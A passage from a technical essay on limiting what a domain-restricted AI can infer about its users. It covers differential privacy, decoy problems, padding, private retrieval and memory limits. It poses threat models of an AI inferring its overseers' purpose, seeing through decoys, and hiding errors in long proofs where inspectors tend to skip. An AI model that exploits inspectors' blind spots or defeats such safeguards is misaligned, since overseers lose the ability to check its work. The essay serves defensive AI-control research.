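Survey researchers used a procedure with this property long before anybody defined it. Suppose they ask people whether they have broken the law. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person who has broken the law answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person who hasn't does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" is weak evidence about the person who gave it,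 but researchers can still estimate how many people have broken the law. If 40% of a large sample answer "yes", the true share is about 2 × 0.40 − 0.5, or 30%.

The two-purpose institute's problems leak information in this way, although nobody designed them to. With proportions of 60/40, one problem has an ε of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, with respect to the institute's purpose.

For numerical answers the usual tool is the Laplace mechanism. The database computes the true answer f(x) and adds random noise. The size of the noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's record can change the answer. The noise follows the Laplace distribution, two exponential curves back to back, with scale b = Δ/ε, and a noise value of t has density

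(1/2b) × exp(−|t| / b)

To see why this works, compare the densities of one output z under the two databases. Their ratio is

exp( ε(|f(y) − z| − |f(x) − z|) / Δ )

By the triangle inequality the bracket is at most |f(x) − f(y)|, which is at most Δ, so the ratio is at most e^ε.

For a question of the form "how many people…", Δ is 1. Dwork and Roth consider counting how often each of 10,000 first names occurs in the 2010 US census, which covered over 300 million people. With ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 counts is off by more than about 12. Noise distorts totals for small groups much more. If the invented college caps salaries at $25,000 and answers with ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of $50,000. The difference between the two totals reveals almost nothing about Dodd, but the noise also makes the answer for the women's total, which is really $90,000, almost useless.

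The definition is attractive against a very capable observer because its guarantee holds regardless of the observer's computing power or outside knowledge. No amount of computation on an output can undo the randomness that produced it. The attacks on Netflix ratings worked by matching them to other sources, and the older defences depended on guessing which sources an attacker would have.

### How the budget runs out

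Each differentially private answer loses some privacy, and the simplest rule for the total loss is to add the epsilons and, separately, the deltas. A privacy budget is a cap on that total. The rule holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, just as the sum of capacities does for an adaptive observer.

The privacy budget is also based on the worst case. Ten of the institute's problems have a total privacy loss of 4.1, which would let an observer guess the purpose with 98% confidence, but only if all ten are of the same type. On average, the observer is right 73% of the time.

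A better rule, from a 2010 paper by Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan, uses the fact that such runs are rare. For k answers that each cost ε, the total is at most

ε √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

except with a small probability that the extra allowance δ covers. Take 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1. Under the basic rule they cost 100. With δ equal to one in a million, the first term of the advanced rule is 0.1 × √27,631 = 16.6 and the second is 10.5, so the total is about 27.

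The saving arises because false answers partly cancel true ones. Suppose each answer is a noisy yes or no with ε = 0.1. The answer is true 52.5% of the time and moves the observer's log odds 0.1 towards the truth; otherwise it moves them 0.1 away. The average movement is only 0.005 per answer. Over 1,000 answers, that adds up to 5, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The chance of a total above 20 is roughly one in a million, so even 27 is a cautious figure.

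For short runs, the advanced rule gives a higher total than the basic rule. At ε = 0.1, its total is lower only after about 35 answers. Its total of 27 for 1,000 answers is still very large, since e²⁷ is more than 500 billion. To keep the total for 1,000 answers within 1, ε can be at most about 0.0058 per answer under the advanced rule and 0.001 under the basic rule. Compared with ε = 0.1, each answer then needs about 17 times as much noise under the advanced rule and 100 times as much under the basic rule.

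#### Filters and odometers

The advanced rule assumes that the privacy loss allowed for each answer is fixed in advance. Real analysts choose the loss for each answer after seeing the earlier results. In 2016 Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Vadhan defined two tools for this. A privacy filter is a stopping rule that blocks the next answer if it would take the total loss above the budget. A privacy odometer shows a running upper limit on the total loss so far, which has to be valid at every moment, even one the analyst picked because the reading looked good.

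With the basic rule, a filter adds up how much of the budget each question uses. If the budget is 1 and the analyst has used 0.8, the filter refuses a question that would use 0.3. This refusal leaks nothing, because it depends only on amounts that the analyst already knows. Later work showed that filters can also use the advanced rule without weakening its guarantee. An institute could run a filter on its problems, but only if the amount each problem used didn't depend on the secret.

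#### Continual observation

When a database keeps publishing updated figures, an observer can keep watching them, just as an AI that remembers past sessions can keep observing its institute. Suppose a hospital publishes the running total of its flu cases every second for 12 days, about a million times, and wants the whole series to have ε = 1 for each case. A case on the first morning affects nearly every total in the series. If the hospital adds separate noise to each total, each one gets about a millionth of the privacy budget, so its noise must have a scale of about a million.

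In 2010 two groups of researchers found a much better method. The hospital adds noise to subtotals for blocks of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, up to the whole period. Each case falls into only 21 blocks, one of each length, so the noise in each subtotal needs a scale of 21. The hospital can then compute any running total by adding at most 20 of these subtotals, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 130 cases.

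This protects single cases. A patient who visits the hospital 30 times in the 12 days could affect 30 times as many blocks, so the guarantee for everything about that patient is 30 times weaker. Researchers call a guarantee for a single case event-level and a guarantee for everything about a person user-level. In Dwork and Roth's example, a film recommendation system can hide whether somebody rated one particular western and still reveal that they love westerns.

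### Real budgets and their critics

The largest public use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau adopted it after attacking its own 2010 tables. The bureau reconstructed a record for every resident from the published totals, matched the records to commercial databases and confirmed the identities of about 52 million people, 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that chance alone would produce many of the reconstructed matches.

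The Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for facts about people and 2.47 for facts about housing. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained with differential privacy, with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. The table shows how far each total ε could shift the belief of an observer who starts out thinking two databases are equally likely, ignoring δ.

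| Total ε | Largest change in the odds | A 50% guess becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 (VaultGemma, per training sequence) | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 17.14 (US census, per person) | 28 million times | 99.999996% |

The census figure drew complaints from both sides. Some redistricting experts and local officials said the noise made the counts for small areas unreliable, and the state of Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the Bureau from using it. The Bureau had proposed a total of 12.2 two months earlier and raised it to make the counts more accurate. Many privacy researchers consider even 12.2 far too high. McSherry said in 2017, about an Apple system, that a value much above 1 isn't very reassuring.

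A large ε doesn't prove that data are exposed. The census budget covers many tables at several geographic levels, and an attacker would need all of them and some luck to learn as much as the budget allows. But the protection then comes from the practical difficulty of the attack, as it did for AOL's users. Dwork and Roth observe that failing to meet even ε = 15 may be anything from meaningless to a complete breach.

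#### The price for search logs

Query logs are hard to release privately because most of their value lies in rare and varied entries. *Publishing Search Logs* (Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2018) compared several guarantees. The weakest is k-anonymity, which hides each user in a group of at least k users. In practice it counts accounts, not people, so an attacker can open k − 1 accounts and type somebody's likely query from each, leaving that person hidden only among fake users.

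Pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, fails for the opposite reason. Suppose 60 users typed a query, and the algorithm publishes it with 90% probability. Removing one user's history can lower that probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing all 60 lowers it by at most e^(60ε). With ε = 0.1, the algorithm must publish the query at least 0.2% of the time even if nobody typed it. The same may be true of a billion possible queries, so the published log could contain two million that nobody typed.

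Allowing a small δ solves this. ZEALOUS, the algorithm that Götz and colleagues analyse, limits how many entries each user contributes, drops rare entries, adds Laplace noise to the remaining counts and then drops any count below a second threshold. In their experiments on two search-engine tasks, its output was about as useful as a k-anonymous log. But it releases only counts of frequent items, so it would drop most of the problems a research team poses, as the Commission's entity threshold would.

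### When the AI is the analyst

To apply this to a domain-restricted AI, we treat the AI as the analyst, the users and their institute as the data, and the transcript as the output. The randomness must then come from how the problems are chosen.

That has a serious drawback, because users want an answer to the problem they have. Suppose a team needs one of 16 problems on a menu, and software is e^ε times as likely to send that problem as any one of the others. At ε = 1, the software sends the right problem 15% of the time, compared with 6% if it picked at random. For it to send the right problem 90% of the time, ε must be 4.9. Four such choices use a privacy budget of 19.6, the same total that the Census Bureau used for its redistricting data.

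Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, reach a similar result in a similar setting. An auditor decides which organisations to inspect, partly from insiders' reports. An organisation that is inspected may work out that somebody reported it, and retaliate. Richter and Kusner require that one report change the probability of any record of inspections by at most δ. They prove that if the auditor achieves this by applying randomised response to each selection, its inspections can beat purely random ones by at most δ, however long it continues. With a small δ, the auditor therefore gains little from the reports.

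A guarantee of this kind would at least limit the leakage to a definite number of bits. If any two possible secrets produce each transcript with probabilities within a factor of e^ε of each other, then seeing the transcript can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most e^ε, whatever the observer's prior. That is a min-entropy leakage of at most 1.44 bits per unit of ε, so the 20 bits in the 2019 critic's example correspond to an ε of about 14.

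#### Facts about everyone

Differential privacy compares databases that differ in one record. It deliberately lets the analyst learn anything that stays the same when any one person's record is removed. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads it may raise a smoker's premiums. The study has then cost the smoker money, but the definition doesn't count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record.

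That promise is sensible for somebody deciding whether to join a medical study, but it leaves out most of what the overseers of a domain-restricted AI worry about. Suppose that 40 of an institute's 50 inspectors skip the middle of any proof longer than 30 pages, and that the AI receives this count with ε = 1. The noise is typically about 1, so the AI learns that roughly four in five inspectors skip. If one inspector leaves, the count changes by at most 1 and the conclusion stands. Each inspector's privacy is well protected, but the AI can still hide errors in the middle of long proofs, where most inspectors would miss them.

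A stronger promise, that the AI will learn nothing at all about people, is impossible to keep if the AI is to solve problems. Cryptographers define security for encrypted messages in a similar way, but Dwork and Roth explain why such a definition can't work for data analysis. Encryption hides a message from an eavesdropper but not from its intended reader. In data analysis the intended reader and the eavesdropper are the same party, so hiding everything from one hides everything from the other. The AI is in the same position, because it has to read a problem to solve it.

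Differential privacy can still hide the quirks of a small panel. If the guarantee is ε = 0.1 for each inspector and the panel has five inspectors, an AI that starts out 50% sure which of two entirely different panels it faces can become at most 62% sure. This is why Dwork, Feldman and colleagues could use the same mathematics to stop developers from overfitting a test set.

#### Groups of problems

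An institute's purpose is like a fact about a population because it shows in every problem the institute asks. If software guarantees a privacy budget of ε for each problem, the AI can't be sure whether the institute asked any particular one, but it can still see what most of them are about.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records. If changing one record multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Changing the institute's purpose could change every problem it sends. With ε = 0.1 for each problem, a 50% guess at the purpose could rise to 73% after 10 problems, 88% after 20 and 99.3% after 50.

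The advanced rule doesn't rescue this. It relies on separate random errors that partly cancel, whereas here the guarantee has to cover the whole group changing at once. Dwork and Roth note that no theorem could give the same saving for groups, even if δ is 0. If δ is above 0, it also grows quickly, from δ for one record to

k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ

for k of them. With ε = 0.1 and δ equal to one in a million, this comes to 0.7% for 50 problems and about 2 for 100. A probability can't exceed 1, so by then the guarantee is empty.

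VaultGemma's budget applies to one training sequence of 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 800 words. By the same formula, the guarantee is meaningless for anything that spans 12 sequences, about the length of a long magazine article, though a sharper analysis of the training might extend it to more sequences. Google says that if many sequences contain a fact, the model will generally know it.

An institute could choose a larger unit and set the budget for that directly.

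| What the guarantee hides | What the AI can still learn |
|---|---|
| One problem | The institute's purpose and its staff's habits |
| One person's problems and verdicts | The purpose, and habits that several staff share |
| Everything from one institute | What many institutes have in common |

The third row makes sense only if the AI serves many institutes and either the software mixes their problems or the guarantee covers what the AI carries from one institute to the next. If the AI served a single institute, that institute's transcript would have to look nearly the same whatever its purpose was, so the AI would be of little use to it.

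The table has no fourth row for human psychology because hiding human psychology would require the transcript to be nearly the same whatever people were like, and then people couldn't choose the problems.

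## Decoy problems, shuffling and hidden access patterns

When software picks an institute's problems partly at random, it often fails to send the one the team needs. Decoys, which are problems posed only to hide which problems matter, avoid that failure because the team always sends its real problem. Software sends the decoys with it, and the team discards their answers. Decoys give the AI more work, and they protect the team only if the AI can't tell them from the real problem.

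### TrackMeNot

TrackMeNot, a free Firefox extension, appeared in August 2006, after AOL published its users' searches. It sends automatic searches to a search engine to hide the ones the user typed. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008), two of its developers, counted over 350,000 downloads.

Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, worked out the extension's behaviour from its source code. It starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and recent public searches, and sends one at intervals. It then replaces phrases on the list with words from result pages, including those for the user's own searches, so the decoys drift towards the user's interests. It can also send several related searches in quick succession and click on some of the results, as a person would.

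Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot using the searches of 60 users from the AOL log. They treated the first two months of each user's searches as history that a search engine would already have, and replayed the third month through a browser running TrackMeNot. They also ran a separate copy of TrackMeNot for a week to collect 42,334 decoys. They then trained standard classifiers on the users' histories and these decoys to label each search as real or automatic, using only its words. On average, the classifiers found 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones.

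A real search was therefore about 2,400 times as likely as a decoy to be labelled real. If a user sent nine decoys for every real search, 99.6% of the searches labelled real would be real. The label is less reliable when there are far more decoys per real search. At one decoy a minute, TrackMeNot sends 43,200 in 30 days, and the classifier would label about nine of them as real. If the user made 100 real searches that month, it would also label 49 of those as real, so 85% of its "real" labels would be correct. If the user made only ten, about a third would be correct.

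Sending more decoys didn't make the real searches harder to find, though. Peddinti and Saxena ran the same user's searches with different decoy rates, up to ten a minute, and one classifier found 56.25% of the real searches at every rate. The share found varied much more between users, from under 10% to 100%.

The classifiers needed labelled examples of each user's own searches. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on another person's history, the classifiers found none of the real searches. A domain-restricted AI would start without labels, but it could infer some from the transcript, because a problem that somebody follows up on is probably real.

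*TrackMeNot* (2011), a later paper on the extension, acknowledges that the first versions were fairly simple and gave no strong guarantees. According to Houssiau and colleagues in *Web Privacy*, a review of decoy systems for web search found that every system it evaluated could be attacked. Some developers replied that they were more interested in protesting data collection than in giving users robust protection.

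### What gives a decoy away

The content of a decoy can reveal that it is a decoy, as it did for TrackMeNot. A real hull problem might contain the density of steel, 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre. A decoy with a density of 4,112 would look odd to an AI with knowledge of materials.

Timing can also expose decoys. If someone searches only at weekends, any weekday search must be automatic. Peddinti and Saxena suggested this was why their classifiers found nearly all the real searches of such people. But the classifiers didn't use dates and did just as well on people who searched throughout the week, so they probably relied on the wording of the searches. An institute can prevent timing from exposing decoys by releasing every batch at a fixed time.

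Repeated interest in the same topic is the hardest thing to hide. Suppose a team works on one of 1,000 topics, and software draws the topics of its decoys at random from the same 1,000. After 100 real problems and 900 decoys, a typical topic has come up about once and the team's topic about 100 times. The AI can then identify the team's topic without knowing whether any particular problem is real or a decoy.

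Recent systems for hiding prompts from chatbots have the same problem. *PromptPET* (Yang, Figueira et al., 2026) describes software that can add decoy details to a prompt before it leaves the user's computer. If the user asks for a therapist, the software might also ask for a dentist, then delete that part of the reply. In the paper's tests, the software recovered the real answer 97.6% of the time. But if the user asks about therapists five times and the software picks a new decoy each time, only the therapist request appears every time. The paper leaves attacks that compare prompts over time to future work.

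A decoy interest that also recurs should work better. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) proposes decoys written for an invented persona whose traits differ from the user's. In that study, an observer sees which websites a research agent visits and tries to reconstruct the user's prompt. A single decoy prompt lowered two measures of the observer's success by 0.10 and 0.23. A battery institute could similarly run an imaginary submarine project, but it would have to keep it going as long as the real one.

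### Nine decoys for every problem

The two-purpose institute sends type A problems 60% of the time if it works on batteries and 40% of the time if it works on submarines. Suppose software adds nine decoys to each real problem, and tosses a fair coin to choose the type of each decoy. For a battery institute, the share of type A problems among everything the AI sees is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 51%

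For a submarine institute it is 49%. The gap between the two is a tenth as wide as before, so by the inverse-square rule the AI needs about 10,000 problems instead of 100 to guess the purpose correctly 98% of the time. One in ten of those problems is real, so the institute can send about 1,000 real problems before the AI reaches that accuracy.

With d decoys per real problem, both the AI's work and the number of real problems it needs to see grow by a factor of d + 1. In this example, the AI does ten times the work, and if the institute has ten real problems each working day, the AI reaches 98% after 100 working days instead of ten.

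This works only because the coin tosses add uncertainty. If the software instead sent exactly 45 decoys of each type with every ten real problems, the AI could subtract 45 from each total to find how many real problems there were of each type.

### Padding

Padding means adding decoys until every batch has the same visible mix of problem types. Suppose the institute sends ten real problems in each batch, and software adds decoys until the batch has ten of type A and ten of type B. If seven of the real problems are type A and three are type B, it adds three decoys of type A and seven of type B. The AI does only twice the work and always sees ten of each type. The mix has only one possible value, so by the counting bound it reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits, no matter how many batches the institute sends.

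The institute could save some of that work by filling each type up to eight problems and holding any extra problems for the next batch. Only about one in twenty batches of ten new problems contains more than eight of one type. The AI would then solve 16 problems instead of 20 for every ten real ones.

The zero-bit result depends on several assumptions.

**The institute must know which types to balance.** If problems also come in four sizes and five levels of difficulty, there are 40 combinations. To hide ten real problems, the institute would need ten in each combination, or 400 in total. An AI might still notice a feature nobody thought to balance, such as which variable the team writes first.

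**The AI must not be able to recognise decoys.** If it did slightly better than the TrackMeNot classifiers, spotting 49% of the real problems and never mistaking a decoy for one, it would recognise about 49 of the first 100 real problems and guess the institute's purpose correctly about 92% of the time. The table shows roughly how many real problems the AI needs to guess correctly 98% of the time if it instead labels each problem as real or decoy with a fixed accuracy and makes its errors independently.

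| Protection | Problems solved per real one | Real problems needed for 98% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| Nine random decoys, unrecognisable | 10 | 1,000 |
| Padding, AI labels 80% correctly | 2 | 190 |
| Padding, AI labels 60% correctly | 2 | 1,300 |
| Padding, unrecognisable decoys | 2 | No number is enough |

*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how recognisable decoy prompts are. Its system makes decoys by changing the private details in a question, so a request for career advice for somebody in cybersecurity might go out with the same request for other professions. When the researchers chose the details at random, classifiers scored about 80% at telling real prompts from decoys. When a language model first removed implausible combinations, the classifiers scored at most 63% with one version of the filter and 58% with another. The paper calls this score F1 in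 one place and AUC in another, so it can't be matched exactly to a row of the table. The results still suggest that filtering helps a lot but leaves some signal that an observer could accumulate.

**Real and decoy problems must be in random order.** If software put the real problems first and added the decoys at the end, each problem's position would reveal whether it was real. Shuffling is easy when the problems are independent. It is harder when one problem builds on the answer to another, because the two must go in separate batches.

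**The institute must treat all answers the same way.** If it keeps ten answers and visibly discards the other ten, or if its later problems build only on answers to the real problems, the AI can work out which problems were decoys. The institute would therefore have to follow up the decoys too. To hide a ten-step investigation, it would need ten-step decoy investigations in which each new problem follows sensibly from the previous answer.

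The institute could use another AI to write these follow-ups, but that AI would need a model of humans to predict what researchers would ask next. If it imitated people well, its decoys could hide the institute's purpose, but they would also give the domain-restricted AI more examples of how people choose problems, from which it could learn about human researchers in general.

### Retrieving a record without revealing which

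A server can also conceal a choice from itself by doing the same work whatever the user wants. Suppose a server holds a database and a user wants one record without showing which. The simplest method is to download everything. In 1995 Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan called this problem private information retrieval, and found methods that need much less communication when several servers hold copies of the database. A basic version with two servers, for records of one bit each, works like this:

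1. The user tosses a coin for each record to choose a random set of records, and sends that set to the first server.
2. The user sends the second server the same set with one change. If the wanted record is in the set, the user takes it out, and otherwise adds it.
3. Each server replies with 0 if its set contains an even number of 1s, and with 1 if it contains an odd number.
4. If the replies differ, the wanted bit is 1. If they agree, it is 0.

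If the database is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the user wants the third bit, coin flips might select the first and fourth records. The first server finds two 1s and replies 0. The second server also counts the third record, finds three 1s and replies 1. The replies differ, so the third bit is 1. Each server sees a completely random set and learns nothing about the user's choice, unless the two servers share the sets they received. Sending the sets takes long messages, which the later methods shorten.

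A single server can do something similar with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user sends an encrypted 1 for the wanted record and an encrypted 0 for every other record. The server multiplies each record by its encrypted number and adds the results, which gives the wanted record in encrypted form. It has to process every record, because skipping one would show that the user didn't want it.

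#### Oblivious memory

A program can encrypt the data it keeps in someone else's storage, but the storage owner can still see which addresses the program reads. Reading the same address every morning reveals a habit. Oblivious memory hides these access patterns.

Path ORAM, a scheme from 2013, arranges storage as a tree. The program assigns each block of data to a random leaf and keeps the block somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read a block, it fetches everything on the path, assigns the block to a new random leaf, and writes the path back with fresh encryption. The storage owner sees activity along a random path each time, even if the program keeps reading the same block.

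Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky showed that protection of this kind has a minimum cost. Suppose there are N blocks and the program makes q requests, so there are N^q possible sequences of requests. The storage owner sees t accesses, and that visible pattern must be able to serve every one of those sequences. At each access the program can secretly do only some limited number of things, c, such as deciding which block in its small private memory to put down. The pattern can therefore serve at most cᵗ sequences, so

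cᵗ ≥ N^q, which gives t/q ≥ log N / log c

The number of accesses per request grows with the logarithm of the storage size. With a million blocks and c = 2, each request needs at least 20 accesses. The argument for this limit assumed that the program moves whole blocks. In 2018 Kasper Green Larsen and Jesper Buus Nielsen proved a logarithmic limit without that assumption, for schemes that must answer each request before seeing the next.

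### Hiding in a crowd

In the shuffle model of differential privacy, each person adds randomness to their message, and a separate party removes the names and mixes up the order before the observer sees the messages. In the survey where coin tosses decide whether people answer truthfully about breaking the law, a "yes" is three times as likely from somebody who broke the law as from somebody who didn't, so an observer who sees names gets evidence about whether each person broke it.

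Suppose 1,000 people answer and the observer sees only the number who said "yes". The other 999 people's coin tosses make that number vary by about 14 either way. Even if the observer knows the truth about all 999, the last person's record changes the probability of any likely total by a factor of at most about 1.12. Only unusual totals, which occur in about three in every thousand surveys, have larger changes.

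*Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with decoys. It describes a system developed at Apple that lets phones search a server's database for items similar to their own. Asi and colleagues point out that many older decoy systems assumed the observer had no background data or didn't know how the decoys were made, and failed against better-informed observers. Wally's guarantee comes from differential privacy instead.

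The server sorts its database into clusters of similar items, and each phone needs to search the cluster nearest to its own item. To do so, the phone:

1. encrypts a numerical description of the item, which the server can compare with its records but can't read;
2. adds a random number of fake queries to clusters chosen at random;
3. sends every query separately, at a random second within a fixed period, through a service that removes its identity.

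The server sees how many queries each cluster received but not who sent them. Half a million phones generate their fake queries independently, and together these queries add the right amount of noise.

The guarantee for one period has an epsilon of 0.1 and a very small delta. Adding the epsilons gives a total of 1 after ten periods and 10 after a hundred, though Asi and colleagues say a tighter calculation would slow this growth. They estimate that Wally can answer 25,974 queries a second on 10,000 processor cores with a database of 3.2 million entries, compared with 909 for Tiptoe, an earlier system that processes the whole database for every query.

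Wally needs few fake queries per user because it has so many users. With the paper's settings, the formula in its security theorem requires about 6,500 fake queries per cluster in each period. With 256 clusters, that is about 1.7 million, or 3.3 for each of 500,000 phones, although the paper gives a figure below two. An institute of 50 people running Wally without other users would need about 33,000 fake queries per person. Padding suits a single institute better because one program has access to the whole batch and can fill exactly the gaps.

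Apple uses homomorphic encryption, private information retrieval and private nearest-neighbour search in Enhanced Visual Search, which matches places in people's photos to a list of landmarks. According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the feature also masks each request with fake information.

### A solver has to read the problem

Methods for hiding requests from a storage server carry over only partly to an AI that solves problems. The server can find a record without information about why anybody wants it, but the AI has to work on the content of the problem. Yang and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, which must receive a prompt in readable form to give a useful reply.

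Private retrieval can also hide which problem people need solved when there are few possible problems. If there are only 16, the AI can solve them all and the institute can use whichever answer it needs, which is equivalent to downloading the whole database. This removes the 4 bits that the choice could reveal, but takes 16 times the work. Solving every possible problem is impossible when people write problems freely, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible problems that are 1,000 bits long.

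Oblivious memory hides a program's access pattern from the owner of its storage. A domain-restricted AI is normally the program, so the method would keep other people from seeing which data the AI reads, but would hide nothing from the AI. It could help if the AI managed a library of proved lemmas and the institute wanted to hide which ones its staff looked up.

Shuffling can help if many institutes share one AI. In SharedRequest, users who ask the same general question split the cost of decoys, which cuts the bill by up to 5.6 times compared with each paying for their own. A third party groups the questions and adds the decoys. Users encrypt their private details so that only the AI provider can read them, not the third party. The provider doesn't learn who asked, but this protection fails if the third party and the provider work together.

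With 50 institutes in such a pool, the AI would see that somebody was designing hulls but not which institute. It would also struggle to connect several verdicts to one team, so it would be less likely to learn that team's blind spots. But mixing wouldn't hide habits that most teams share.

### Computing on encrypted problems

In principle, a solver could work on an encrypted problem and return an encrypted answer that only the institute could read. That is much harder than comparing photos, because a neural network performs long chains of multiplications and each one makes the encrypted result noisier.

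Asi and colleagues found that multiplying two encrypted lists of numbers takes 2.5 milliseconds on one processor, compared with 0.02 milliseconds when only one list is encrypted. Multiplying two encrypted lists also adds about 26 bits of noise. Their encrypted numbers have room for 83 bits, some of which must hold the data, so the result would become unreadable after roughly two such multiplications in a row. Comparing an encrypted photo with unencrypted records needs only the faster kind of multiplication, and only once. A language model would need much larger encrypted numbers or a slow procedure that repeatedly removes the noise.

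Other systems split the calculation between several parties so that no party sees the user's data. Mai and colleagues say that these methods require a lot of computing and communication. They compare four cryptographic systems for running language models and list none of them as able to generate text, which a domain-restricted AI would have to do to write long proofs.

Even if encrypted solving took little compute, it would protect the institute from whoever runs the AI but not from what the AI itself infers during a session. It would help more afterwards, because the stored transcript would be unreadable without the institute's key. Nobody could train a later version of the AI on those problems unless the institute agreed to decrypt them.

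## Memory limits and retraining on past use

The AI guesses the two-purpose institute's purpose correctly 98% of the time after 100 problems only if it can remember them. If the institute sends ten problems per session and the AI keeps nothing between sessions, it guesses correctly 73% of the time in the thousandth session, the same as in the first. Such sessions are called stateless episodes. They need no decoys and don't delay anyone's work, although users have to supply any background again each time.

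### How much a small memory can hold

If the AI carries M bits of memory from one session to the next, that memory has 2ᴹ possible contents. By the counting bound, it therefore holds at most M bits of information about the users and can increase the chance of guessing any secret by a factor of at most 2ᴹ. The current session's problems leak additional information.

A memory limit protects a large secret well. With 7 bits of memory, an AI's chance of guessing the secret rises by a factor of at most 128. Its chance of identifying which of 300 million people wrote a problem would rise from one in 300 million to at most about one in 2.3 million, however many years it had been running. The same factor limits how far an AI can adapt to one panel of inspectors. A year of choices among 16 designs can reveal up to 1,000 bits, but if the AI keeps only 7 of them, a one-in-a-million chance of fooling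 the panel rises to at most 128 in a million.

The institute's purpose is only one bit of information, and 7 bits of memory are enough to infer it. A 7-bit counter can hold any whole number from 0 to 127, so it can count the type A problems among 100. If the count is above 50, the AI guesses batteries. It will be right 98% of the time, exactly as often as an AI that remembers all 100 problems in order, because in this example the order gives no information about the purpose.

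An even smaller counter will do. Let it go up by one for each type A problem and down by one for each type B problem, and stop when it reaches either end of its range. The AI guesses batteries if the counter is above zero, submarines if it is below, and tosses a coin at zero. In the long run, the counter of a battery institute must rise from any value i to i + 1 as often as it falls back:

0.6 × P(i) = 0.4 × P(i + 1)

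Each value is therefore 1.5 times as likely as the one below it, and adding up the values above zero gives the AI's accuracy.

| Memory | What the AI keeps | Correct guesses in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | The type of the last problem | 60% |
| 3 bits | A counter from −3 to 3 | 80% |
| 4 bits | A counter from −7 to 7 | 95% |
| 5 bits | A counter from −15 to 15 | 99.8% |

A short counter even has an advantage if the institute changes its purpose, because it will usually reflect the change within a few dozen problems, while a complete tally of several years' work would take years to do so.

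Secrets with many possible values need only slightly more. Suppose the institute may be working on any of 1,000 topics, and more than half of its 100 problems concern one of them. The AI can find that topic with 10 bits for a topic's number and 7 for a counter:

1. If the counter is at zero, store the new problem's topic and set the counter to 1.
2. Otherwise, add 1 if the new problem has the stored topic.
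3. Subtract 1 if it has a different one.

Each subtraction cancels one problem against another with a different topic. Problems on the main topic outnumber all the others combined, so they can't all be canceled, and the topic stored at the end must be the main one.

### Secrets that do need a large memory

Some facts are much harder to learn with a small memory. In parity learning, the secret is a random string of n binary digits. Each example lists some randomly chosen positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of 1s in them. If the secret is 1011 and an example lists the first and third positions, both digits are 1, so the answer is "even".

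A learner with enough memory can find a secret of n binary digits by storing slightly more than n examples and solving them together as equations. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) puts the memory needed at (n + 1)² bits, or about 125 kilobytes for a secret of 1,000 digits. A learner with very little memory can instead try every possible string in turn, rejecting each one at the first example it doesn't fit. This takes little more than n bits of memory, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try for a 1,000-digit secret.

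Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. The proof first considers learners whose memory holds a set of equations that the secret satisfies. To reach a particular state with n/5 independent equations, such a learner needs about n/5 examples that fit that state's equations, and a random example fits with exponentially small probability. The chance of reaching that state is therefore around 2^(−cn²) for some constant c, and a learner with a small memory has too few states for these chances to add up to a significant total. The harder part of the proof shows that a learner that stores something other than equations can be imitated by one that stores equations, though the imitation needs many more states.

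Inferring a purpose from frequencies takes less memory than parity learning. Every type A problem moves the odds towards batteries by the same factor of 1.5, so the AI can add its evidence to a running total and forget the problem. In parity learning, a typical example reveals nothing about any single digit until it is combined with many others, so the learner has to store the examples.

An inspector's habits might be too complicated to describe with a frequency. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), researchers have proved similar bounds for other kinds of rule, including decision trees, which are a more plausible model of how somebody checks a proof. But these bounds are hard to rely on for two reasons.

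The memory lower bounds for learning parities assume that examples arrive at random, but an AI that submits designs for inspection partly chooses its own examples. A parity learner that could choose its examples would ask about one position at a time and learn an n-bit secret with n questions and n bits of memory.

Raz's learner also can't look at an old example again unless it has stored it, whereas institutes often send the same problem again. Garg, Raz and Tal later proved a weaker bound for a learner that sees the same examples twice. It applies only to memories well below n^1.5 bits, and the number of examples required grows like 2 to the power of a multiple of √n instead of n.

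Raz also applies the result to encryption. People who share a random n-digit key can hide each message bit with the answer to a fresh parity question, and an eavesdropper with too little memory can't work out the key. An institute can't choose its staff's habits to be this hard to learn, as a designer can with a key.

### Services that start afresh

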